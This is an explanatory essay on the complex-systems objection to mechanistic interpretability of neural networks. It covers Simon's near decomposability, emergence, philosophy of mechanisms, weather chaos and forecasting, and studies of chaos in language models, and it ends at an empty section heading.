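# Complex-systems arguments against the mechanistic decomposition of neural networks

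## What the complex-systems objection claims

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by identifying its internal parts and working out what each one computes. According to the complex-systems objection, this cannot succeed, or can succeed only in part, because a large network, like the weather or a living body, has very many interacting components whose joint behaviour is hard to infer from studying them one at a time.

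### Neural networks and their inner workings

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of simple steps. Text or images enter it as lists of numbers. Its computing units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. The result is a single number called the neuron's activation. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the activation is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). A common choice of f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

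Much of the dispute depends on the function f. In a neuron with two inputs, both weights equal to 1, and b = −1, the activation is 0 if one input is 1 and the other is 0, but 1 if both are 1. Testing each input alone and adding the results would not predict this, because the effect of one input depends on the other. That dependence is what "nonlinear" means here. Without f, a hundred layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum, and the contributions of the inputs would simply add up.

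Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights. They also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

The makers of a neural network set its weights by training it, not by choosing them by hand. Training starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The makers can read every weight and activation, but they have no account of what those numbers are for.

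Mechanistic interpretability aims to supply that account. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) spells out the belief behind it, that networks have a mechanistic description a human could understand. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) split the work into three stages: divide the network into simpler parts (decomposition), form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. The last two stages depend on the first. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) warns that if the decomposition is wrong, even perfect descriptions of the parts will not explain the whole.

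Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, gives the obvious next word, "Mary", a higher probability than "John". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how it does this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the steps: some attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

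A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the fact that "John" has occurred before. Researchers often find features as directions in activation space, which are patterns across many neurons rather than the activation of just one. The heads that perform the task together form a circuit, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as the smallest piece of the network's computation responsible for a task. Researchers test the explanation by ablation. For example, they switch off the copying heads, or replace their output with what those heads produce on an unrelated sentence, and check whether "Mary" is still the more likely output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes. This one is faithful on this task if the preference for "Mary" stays about as strong when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.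 A collapse would mean that other parts of the network contributed to the preference.

Segerie (2023), in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, pointed out that the analysis explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why it selects those two names as candidates, and that walking through the whole circuit would take a three-hour video.

### The objection, premise by premise

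The best-known statement of the objection is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published on the site AI Frontiers in May 2025. It was prompted by two events. In March, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, their main tool for finding features. In April, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that looked forward to an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The article argues that mechanistic interpretability as a whole starts from a mistaken picture of neural networks as clockwork (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025).

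Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the premise that neural networks consist of "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components". Ablation would find a single strong connection that settled a decision, but if ten thousand weak ones each contribute a little, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and there is no short list of causes to report. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare this to a driver who cannot say why they took one parking space and not the one beside it. The reason may be a shady tree, but often there are only many small influences that the driver could never name. They add that networks are complex because more complex systems turned out to be more powerful.

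According to the objection, such systems also have emergent properties, which appear at a certain level of complexity and are absent from a smaller number of the same components. Complexity researchers use the word more strictly. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) require that the system allow a new, compressed description that still predicts what happens. For example, one can describe a fluid by bulk properties such as pressure and total mass instead of tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. On this definition, an emergent property comes with a shorter description, but that description is not in terms of the smallest parts.

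The methodological premise is therefore that researchers should study neural networks from the top down, just as meteorologists do not follow single molecules and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, as in representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers delete entire layers, and take this as a sign that single components reveal less than the organisation between them.

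The last premise is that compressing an advanced model's terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph long, loses important detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that it loses the long tail of edge cases, the situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. The danger often lies in edge cases, so an explanation that omits them leaves out what safety work needs to know.

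This premise is less tied to complex systems than the others. A list of irregular verbs, for example, is hard to summarize even though it has no emergent properties or nonlinear interactions. Someone could therefore accept the point about edge cases while rejecting every comparison between networks and the weather.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from interpretability's track record. In their view, a series of methods raised hopes and then disappointed, and the field's returns so far are "roughly nonexistent".

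### Four claims under one name

Several different claims shelter under the objection, and each can be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the parts of a network have no stable roles. A neuron or circuit does one thing in one context and something else in another, so a label that fits the examples a researcher has looked at will fail on others. In a December 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt Ellen compared a piece of a network to a piece of a hologram, which shows different structures as the viewing angle changes. He also compared it to the liver. A school pupil learns that the liver filters toxins, a biology student learns a longer list of functions, and a specialist learns that those functions depend on the other organs and on circumstances in more ways than anyone can list. People in the field accept part of this argument. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs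 Philosophy* (2025) acknowledges that neurons, weights and attention heads often do not map cleanly onto functional roles, and that researchers have turned to more abstract units for that reason. But unstable roles alone would not rule out mechanistic decomposition. A computer program can be short even if it uses a memory cell that may hold a price at one moment and a letter at the next.

A separate claim is that no short description of a network is faithful. The premise about edge cases is an informal version, and *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a formal one. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and concludes that an explanation simpler than the model must contain some error. The claim can hold even if every component's role is perfectly stable. For example, each entry in a telephone directory has one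 fixed role, but no summary reproduces the whole directory.

The objection also claims that nobody can predict what the system will do without running it. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much more quickly than the process itself. This is one of fourteen obstacles on Ellen's list. Even for a tiny piece of code, he writes, the only certain way to learn whether it will halt is often to run a copy faster. He also argues that what matters for safety is how a network's outputs affect the world around it, and that inspecting the network does not cover that world. This claim, too, is independent of the others, because a system can be fully explained and still be unpredictable. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, a child can learn all the rules in a few minutes, yet no general method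 can tell whether a given pattern will ever die out.

The remaining claim is that no single decomposition is the right one. Sparse autoencoders are second networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) observes that these features "do not constitute a unique decomposition of model activity", so as candidate mechanisms they are underdetermined, meaning that the data fit more than one set. Several decompositions might all be faithful and useful, but a problem arises when two of them fit the known cases equally well and lead to different predictions about an untested case.

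### Impossible, impractical or always partial

Critics also differ in how much they deny. Some hold that explaining a large network by its parts is impossible. Others think it is possible in principle but would take too much money or time. Others, more modestly, hold that explanations can be correct but will always be partial. Different evidence bears on each claim. Fully explaining one large network by its parts would refute the claim of impossibility. Cheaper or faster methods would gradually weaken the claim of impracticality. Decades of steady progress would still be compatible with the claim that explanations will always be partial.

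Hendrycks first objected on practical grounds, in a June 2022 post co-written for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. The post gave transparency research the top mark for importance and the bottom mark for tractability. It said the area "has been struggling to find a solid line of attack throughout its existence" and had missed its own targets, such as finding a function that someone else had deliberately hidden in a network. This objection is about the field's results, so better results could overturn it.

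Ellen's post, half a year later, went much further and called mechanistic interpretability "a non-starter". His specific claim is that inspecting the internals of advanced AI cannot secure its long-term safety. He allows that researchers can interpret a tiny portion of the ways a network's parts may act. Segerie's essay of August 2023 falls between the two. He called the plan to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones "doomed from the start". He was more tentative about reverse engineering in general, and worried mainly that it was already so hard on toy examples. He has since said that he finds the agenda more feasible, largely because of sparse autoencoders, though he still sees big problems with them.

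In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, Vaintrob (2025) conceded that completely understanding AI systems down to the neuron is neither likely nor desirable. But he rejected the inference that interpretability therefore cannot help with safety.

Despite the categorical title of their 2025 essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly argue that mechanistic interpretability is impractical, not that it is impossible. They write that explaining a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for humans "may be intractable", and that applying a reductionist approach to AI "might be misguided". They also call it a mere assumption that AI reasoning runs on processes a human could grasp, which suggests impossibility, but they offer no argument that such processes cannot exist. Their firm conclusion is that the field should get fewer resources and that "we should assume it will not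 work out". In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) lists a stronger view among the positions he often meets, that interpretability "cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense". This view sometimes rests on the claim that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems until they are useless.

Suzuki and Wang (2026) give the clearest statement of the claim that explanations stay partial. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, they prove that four things cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the AI performs well in it, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour. The theorem rules out only complete explanations. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and they see the theorem as justifying existing methods,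 which were never meant to give complete explanations.

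## When a system can be divided into parts

A system with an enormous number of parts can still be studied one part at a time. Physiologists worked out what the heart does long before they knew much about the liver, although neither organ lasts long without the other. Whether this works depends less on the number of parts than on how strongly each interacts with the rest. The classic treatment is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, an economist who also helped found artificial intelligence, accepted that someone may know every part of a complex system and every law the parts obey, and still find it hard to infer what the whole will do. So, as he put it, "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

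### Strong ties within groups, weak ties between them

Simon noticed that many complex systems consist of groups of components that interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups. He called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through some aggregate, such as an average.

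His example was a perfectly insulated building. The walls between rooms let a little heat through, and the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles let through much more. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within a few hours, but large differences between rooms remain. Days later, the whole building is at one temperature. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the rest of the process.

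The arithmetic is easy to check on a smaller building with four rooms in two pairs, A1 with A2 and B1 with B2. For each degree of difference, heat flows at a rate of 1 between the rooms of a pair and 0.01 between any two rooms of different pairs. The temperature of A1 then changes at the rate

(A2 − A1) + 0.01(B1 − A1) + 0.01(B2 − A1),

and the equation for A2 has the same form. Subtract one from the other and the B terms cancel, which leaves the difference A1 − A2 shrinking at 2.02 times its current size. The same working on the two pairs' averages gives 0.04 for the difference between them. Suppose the rooms start at 30, 20, 15 and 5 degrees. After two units of time, the ten-degree gap inside each pair is below 0.2 degrees, but the gap between the averages has only fallen from 15 to 13.8. Each pair evens out about fifty times faster than the building, so one can study it alone, and later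 treat it as a single room.

If every exchange is instead set to 1, all the rates become 4. The pairs no longer settle before the building as a whole does, and A1 would make as good a pair with B1 as with A2.

Weak links can have nearly the same effect if there are enough of them. With 500 pairs of rooms instead of two and the same link strengths, the rate inside a pair is 11.98 and the rate between pairs is 10. Each link between pairs is still a hundred times weaker than the link inside a pair, but the separation between the rates has almost gone. This example is the strongest support for Hendrycks and Hiscott's premise that networks consist of countless weak connections. But the premise leaves out that weak connections prevent the division only if their effects add up. In a neural network they may not, because weights can be negative as well as positive and many small contributions can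 cancel.

### Why nature might favour such systems

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny share of all imaginable systems, and he used a parable about two watchmakers to explain why they are nevertheless common. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of those units into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when the phone rings. If there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Tempus finishes about 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten subassemblies. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch. He did not take that number seriously as biology, but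 he concluded that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, and that the things we find around us will therefore tend to have parts within parts.

Simon's argument from evolution gives only weak grounds for expecting separable groups in trained networks. Nobody assembles a network from finished pieces. Training shifts every weight a little at each step, and a half-trained network keeps its progress when training pauses. Simon's example of a safe is closer to how training works. Opening a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each would take some fifty billion billion attempts by blind search, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Training gets similar feedback, since the error shows which way to shift each weight. But a dial in Simon's safe clicks regardless of the other dials, whereas the best shift for one weight depends on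 the current values of all the others. Training might therefore succeed without producing any separable groups.

Simon also allowed that the world may look hierarchical because people fail to notice or understand whatever is not. He thought that understanding complex systems without this structure could require more memory and calculation than humans have. The critics of mechanistic interpretability can be read as claiming that large networks are such systems.

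### Emergence

The physicist Philip Anderson gave a different reason for not starting at the lowest level. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", he accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could reconstruct the rest of science from them. An ammonia molecule, which is a small pyramid, turns inside out about thirty billion times a second. A sugar molecule obeys the same laws but is so large that it stays left-handed or right-handed, depending on how it formed. Explaining this requires the molecule's size and history, as well as concepts that are not in the fundamental laws.

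In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe a similar limit for neural networks, though they think it can be overcome. If interpretability explains networks at a level like that of quantum mechanics, but people's questions about AI are more like those of chemistry or social science, the explanations may not answer those questions in any obvious way. This is a reason to choose the level of description carefully. Higher-level explanations can still use parts, as explanations in chemistry do, only larger ones.

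Anderson's argument requires only weak emergence. Burnston (2022), in *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems*, describes strong emergence as a break in nature, traditionally new laws at the higher level that the basic physical laws do not determine, and weak emergence as important higher-level organisation that still results from the basic processes. Strong emergence is implausible in a neural network, because its weights and inputs determine every output by ordinary arithmetic. Weak emergence is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether anyone can trace how the organisation works.

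The philosopher William Wimsatt made the modest kind of emergence more precise by defining when a property of a whole is merely the sum of its parts. He called such a property aggregative if it meets four conditions. It stays the same when parts are swapped for each other or for similar ones. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount. It stays the same when the system is taken apart and put back together differently. The parts do not increase or reduce one another's contributions to it. The mass of a heap of stones very nearly meets all four. A neural network's output is not aggregative, since even a single neuron whose output depends on two inputs jointly violates the last condition. A mechanical clock's timekeeping is not aggregative either, because the gears tell the time in only one arrangement. Wimsatt counted every such failure as emergence and considered it compatible with explaining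 the whole by its parts. Emergence in this sense therefore does not distinguish neural networks from the clockwork with which Hendrycks and Hiscott contrast them.

### What the method takes for granted

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson distinguished two assumptions that biologists make when they search for mechanisms. Decomposition, in their narrower use of the word, is the assumption that a system's activity results from several simpler activities. Localization is the assumption that particular parts carry out these activities. In the example of Mary and John, we decompose the task when we say that GPT-2 Small detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other, and we localize the steps when we say which attention heads perform each one. One assumption can hold without the other, as when a task divides neatly into steps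 but every step is spread over the whole network. Bechtel and Richardson treated both as working assumptions that may turn out wrong. Researchers often begin by attributing a whole ability to one part and end up attributing it to several parts that affect each other.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, listed the assumptions behind studying a system by dividing it into parts. The division must not distort what is being studied, so the parts must operate independently, without feedback loops or other nonlinear interactions. Each part must behave the same when examined alone as it does in the whole. The rules for combining the parts must be simple enough to consider separately from the parts. Leveson was concerned that modern accidents often happen even though every component works as designed.

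In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied this reasoning to deep learning. They argued that analysing parts, or even pairs of parts, cannot capture a network's complexity, and pointed out that language models with attention far outperform older ones that only count short runs of words. The comparison shows that distant words in a text interact, but not that the machinery for handling them can't be divided into parts. The heads that connect "John" with an earlier "John" are a counterexample, at least on one task.

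Language models violate some of Leveson's assumptions more than others. Their components interact nonlinearly throughout the network. Feedback is more limited, because within a single pass information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, and it loops back only when the model takes its own output as input. Examining parts singly is also less of a concern than in a chemical plant, because researchers can leave a component in place, change its activation and observe how the rest of the network responds, as exactly and as often as they like.

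### Parts that change their role

Philosophers of neuroscience have argued for years about a closely related problem. de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, review evidence that abilities do not map stably onto brain networks. Some philosophers conclude that explanation by parts fails in such cases. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein hold that the explanation lies instead in the dynamics and the overall pattern of connections. Charles Rathkopf likewise uses global measures, such as the average number of steps between two points in a network.

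In *Getting over Atomism*, Burnston replies that these arguments refute only one version of decomposition, which he calls atomism. An atomist says what each part does with little reference to the rest of the system, then explains the whole from those fixed functions. Burnston agrees that complexity makes this hopeless. His alternative, contextualism, requires only that one can say what each part is doing within a given context, and that different parts change their roles in different ways as the context changes.

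Burnston supports this with cases in which roles clearly shift. Textbooks describe the visual area MT as a motion detector, but 94 per cent of its cells respond to both motion and depth, so dividing the area into smaller parts would not isolate a single function. In another experiment, monkeys used the same motor cortex cells to reach for a target and to steer a cursor through an implanted electrode. The cells' firing followed the brain's background rhythm differently in the two tasks, and each pattern returned whenever the monkey went back to that task. He also uses Rathkopf's own measures to argue against him. Researchers who studied people's memory of a virtual town found that one region was a hub of the network both when people recalled distances and when they recalled the order of their visits. From this, they proposed that the region's specific job is to coordinate the others.

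Burnston (2022) argues that parts whose roles change with context are no obstacle to dividing up a system if researchers can find the mechanism that recognises the context and reorganises the system. He imagines a ball bouncing through a board of pegs, with a lever that rearranges the pegs. The overall layout strongly affects where the ball can go, but the lever explains the layout and the collisions explain each path. A real case comes from an experiment in which mice had to compare two stimuli separated by a delay and lick left or right accordingly. Disabling a motor area during the delay disrupted the choice, whereas disabling part of the frontal cortex did so only while the first stimulus was present. This suggests that the motor area helps make the comparison rather than merely carrying out a decision made elsewhere.

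Silberstein objects that a theory of mechanisms loosened this far has no distinctive content left. The danger is real. A researcher whose label for a neuron fails can always announce a new context in which the neuron does something else. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a criterion that helps here, although they devised it for comparing explanations in general. An explanation should be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

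log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

Each extra context makes the explanation more complex, so it is worth adding only if it makes the data sufficiently more probable. A single factor that governs a thousand cases easily meets this standard, but a list of a thousand exceptions probably does not. This seems to be the central issue for large language models, which operate in far more contexts than a monkey in a laboratory. Burnston shows that shifting roles are compatible with explanation by parts, but he does not claim that every system has a small set of factors that govern its behavior.

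### Studying networks as biologists would

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should work from the top down because neural networks resemble living things. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw on the same resemblance to recommend mechanistic interpretability instead. They argue that once AI systems are complex enough, people should investigate them as biologists investigate organisms, by looking for patterns, dividing functions, locating them in parts and intervening to test the result.

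Kästner and Crook illustrate the need for this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the part of the image that determined the answer does not explain why the model classifies the image by the label rather than the fruit. Researchers looked inside the model and found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The example is good but narrow, because Kästner and Crook want explanations that capture the functional organisation of the whole model, and these neurons account for only one quirk.

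Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for success. An explanation of this kind must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities inside it, trace an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could fail. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, two programs may sort every list correctly, one by repeatedly picking out the smallest item and the other by merging shorter sorted lists. A description of one would be behaviourally faithful to the other but wrong about how it works.

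Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the field, but they agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that the intelligibility of AI reasoning is an assumption. They think the whole project depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, whose weak form holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of neural networks. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on concepts that no one could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that it is true, and they call on others to prove or refute it.

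### What one would have to measure

A table of heat flows is enough to show that the four rooms in Simon's building divide into pairs. With a neural network, the first difficulty is deciding what the rows and columns of the table should be. If each thermometer in the building reported a different mixture of all four temperatures, a table of influences between the readings would generally show no pairs, even though the building was the same. Neurons may similarly mix several features, so a search that finds no groups among neurons does not rule out groups among features.

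The entries cannot be filled in from the weights alone, because the effect of one part on another depends on what else is active. Researchers would have to change one part, measure the response of the others, and repeat this over many inputs. They would also have to ablate parts together. In the two-input neuron described earlier, the activation is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when only one is. Removing either input lowers the activation by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, not 2. Such non-additive effects make it misleading to study parts separately. Other parts also sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which further hides its influence. Testing every combination is infeasible, since a thousand parts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

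One way to look for groups in such a table comes from Yang (2025), *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*. The method sorts interactions by rough size, joins the parts with the strongest ones, treats each resulting group as a single part, and repeats with weaker interactions. Yang applied it to trade between industries. It has a serious weakness for neural networks because it takes a group's influence on an outside part to be the largest single link between them. In the building with 500 pairs, the largest link is still 0.01, so the method would report separate pairs even though they hardly behave as pairs. Grouping methods can also find clusters in random numbers, so a fair test would compare the trained network with an untrained one of the same design.

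A more direct test uses Simon's claim that, in the long run, each group depends only on a summary of what happens inside the others. This claim also applies to a language model, even though a model does not settle slowly like a warming building. Suppose that the rest of GPT-2 Small uses only which name the detecting heads found repeated, and where. Researchers could then replace those heads' output with their output on a different sentence that has the same repeated name in the same place, and the prediction should hardly change. They would have to do this for all the groups at once, because errors too small to notice individually can add up. They would also have to use kinds of text that played no part in choosing the groups.

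Whether a network can be divided into parts depends on the precision required. Simon noted that how many systems count as nearly decomposable depends on how good an approximation one insists on, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A division that predicts 95 per cent of a model's behaviour might be good enough to correct a common mistake but not to rule out a rare, dangerous one. The critics would be right about a network if, at the precision that matters, researchers had to keep enlarging the groups of components until only the whole network passed the test. Even then, the finding would hold only for the kinds of parts the researchers had tried.

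## Comparisons with weather, living things and brains

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks with the weather, living things and the human mind because nobody explains those by starting from their smallest parts. The comparison is fair but limited. Meteorologists, biologists and neuroscientists do divide up what they study, with uneven success, and their methods are a better guide to neural networks than the general resemblance.

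### Chaos and the weather forecast

Weather owes much of its reputation for unpredictability to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top. He reduced its motion to three numbers: X for how vigorously the fluid circulates, Y for the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z for how far the temperature departs from an even change with height. With the constants he chose, they obey

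dX/dt = 10(Y − X)

dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z.

The system has no randomness, but its three numbers almost never settle into a repeating pattern, and two starting states that differ imperceptibly eventually lead to very different states, which is behavior scientists now call chaos.

Lorenz illustrated the reason with a simpler rule, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the number was above a half, subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.796, 0.408, 0.816. The gap doubles at each of the first seven steps, and after nine steps the two sequences have reached 0.4 and 0.112. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely would keep predictions accurate for only about ten more steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

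Lorenz concluded that precise forecasts of the distant future are impossible because observations of the atmosphere are never perfect. He thought "distant" could mean a few days or a few centuries. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual estimate of about two weeks to Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. Lorenz later gave a reason to doubt that better instruments would help much. Errors grow fastest in the smallest movements of the air and spread to larger ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the range of accurate forecasts by less than the one before.

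The two-week figure is still in dispute. Vonich and Hakim took GraphCast, a weather model trained on past observations, and adjusted its starting conditions until its predictions matched what had happened. Its forecasts then kept some skill for 33 days. No forecaster could have made these predictions at the time, since finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error at ten days by 86 per cent but reduced a second model's by at most 21 per cent, so they probably corrected many of GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the observations.

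Chaos is a poor argument against explaining a system by its parts, however far ahead the system can be predicted. Lorenz's model of a fluid is chaotic, but three equations explain it completely, and every term in them has a physical meaning. Chaos also differs from computational irreducibility. The doubling rule is chaotic, but anyone who knows the starting number exactly can calculate the thousandth step without calculating the earlier ones.

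### How forecasters divide the air

Lorenz described how meteorologists get from molecules to something they can compute. They first treat the air as a continuous fluid with a density, pressure and velocity at every point, and then keep only the values at the points of a grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) does this for the whole globe. Its *IFS Documentation* describes how its main model steps a discrete version of the equations of motion forward in time. Its *Detailed model description* gives a grid spacing of about 32 kilometres for forecasts of up to 46 days.

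Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than the grid spacing, but they affect the large-scale flow. Forecasters therefore use statistics and simplified physics to estimate their combined effect from the values on the grid, which ECMWF's *Atmospheric physics* calls parameterisation. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble forecasts*, its forecasts cover the weather in detail for the first 15 days and give only the probability of general conditions after that.

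So meteorology, which Hendrycks and Hiscott hold up as an example of working from the top down, calculates the behaviour of the whole from its parts and their interactions. The parts are blocks of air many kilometres wide. This supports their advice not to start at the smallest scale, but it doesn't support the stronger idea that a complex system has no parts worth finding.

Recent work on machine-learned forecasts strengthens the case for coarse parts. In February 2025 ECMWF began running a forecasting system trained on past weather, alongside its physics-based one (ECMWF, 2025). The learned system's errors are now 5 to 15 per cent lower for most variables in the medium range, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026). Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that such systems do well largely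 because their training data leave out the small, fast movements. They tested this on a standard toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at wide intervals, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of networks trained on everything. Pangu-Weather, a published weather model, showed the same pattern. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0. The coarse networks had learned the average effect of the small movements without picking up their fast-growing errors.

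This is good evidence that a higher-level description can predict better than a detailed one. But learned weather models do badly on extremes without precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing small scales are part of the reason. If they are, coarse descriptions fail in the edge cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott most want an explanation to cover.

Averaging works so well for air because molecules of the same gas are interchangeable, so the pressure does not depend on which oxygen molecule is where. Neurons are not interchangeable, because each has its own weights, and swapping the activations of two neurons will usually change what the network does. A network may still have coarse quantities that play the role pressure plays in a gas, but the weather example does not show that it does.

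### Whether language models are chaotic

Researchers can copy a language model's state exactly, so they don't have the forecaster's problem of imperfect observations. A model could still be chaotic in the sense that tiny changes to its input grow until they alter everything it writes. The standard measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the number λ in

d(t) ≈ d(0)e^(λt),

where d(0) is a very small initial difference between two states and d(t) is the difference after time t. If λ is positive, the system is sensitive in the way chaotic systems are.

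*Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar measure to the layers of a model and reports that small, harmless changes at one layer can become large differences at a later one. It calls the measure a "quasi-Lyapunov" exponent. A true Lyapunov exponent describes growth over unlimited time, but a single pass through a model ends after a fixed number of layers.

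Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed the differences over a whole text. They slightly altered the numbers that represent a prompt and had a model with 1.5 billion weights continue from both the original and the altered version, always choosing the most probable next word. In about 90 per cent of the pairs, the continuations were identical at first, and the difference between their activations sometimes shrank. Then a single word differed, and the texts quickly diverged. Jaca and colleagues regard this as a sign of chaos, but they found no smooth exponential growth and could not estimate a reliable exponent, probably because choosing a word discards most of the difference. A change too small to affect the choice does not appear in the text and survives only in what the model has stored about earlier words. When they limited how much earlier text the model could use,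 there was a range of limits at which the altered prompt was excluded before any word had changed, and the texts never diverged.

Even rounding errors inside a computer can change which word a language model ranks first. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the inputs of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, by amounts near the limit of what the arithmetic can represent. Most of these changes made no difference to the final activations, but a few made them jump. Such jumps are most likely to change the next word when two candidates are almost tied, and will rarely do so when one has a clear lead. Islam and colleagues created a near-tie and tested a fine grid of inputs around it. The top-ranked word differed in about 16 per cent of neighbouring pairs.

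The clearest case of chaos comes from a setup that differs from ordinary text generation. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed back the average of all the words' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the vector of a single chosen word, so even the smallest differences affected the next step. In models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, this loop either settled into repeating text or wandered chaotically, with positive exponents. The outcome depended on the temperature T, which makes the probabilities more even when it is high, and on a fixed vector that Jones added to the activations.

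Jones could say a good deal about the chaotic loop. For a model that uses the same vectors to read words and to predict them, its response to a small change is exactly

(1/T) × (covariance of the word vectors) × (response of the network),

where the covariance measures how much the vectors of the competing words differ, given their probabilities. From such derivatives he predicted how many steps the loop would linger near a repeating pattern that had just ceased to exist, and he was within one step of the right answer, on his measure, in 42 of 48 cases. This is a real quantitative theory of a language model in a chaotic state. It is also the kind of theory that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, because it describes the loop as a whole and leaves the work of individual neurons unexplained.

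On present evidence, ordinary text generation is sensitive to small changes but has not been shown to be chaotic in Lorenz's sense. If it were chaotic, that would mainly prevent long-range prediction of what a model will write, and researchers could still explain how the model produces its next word.

### Radios, worms and leukaemia

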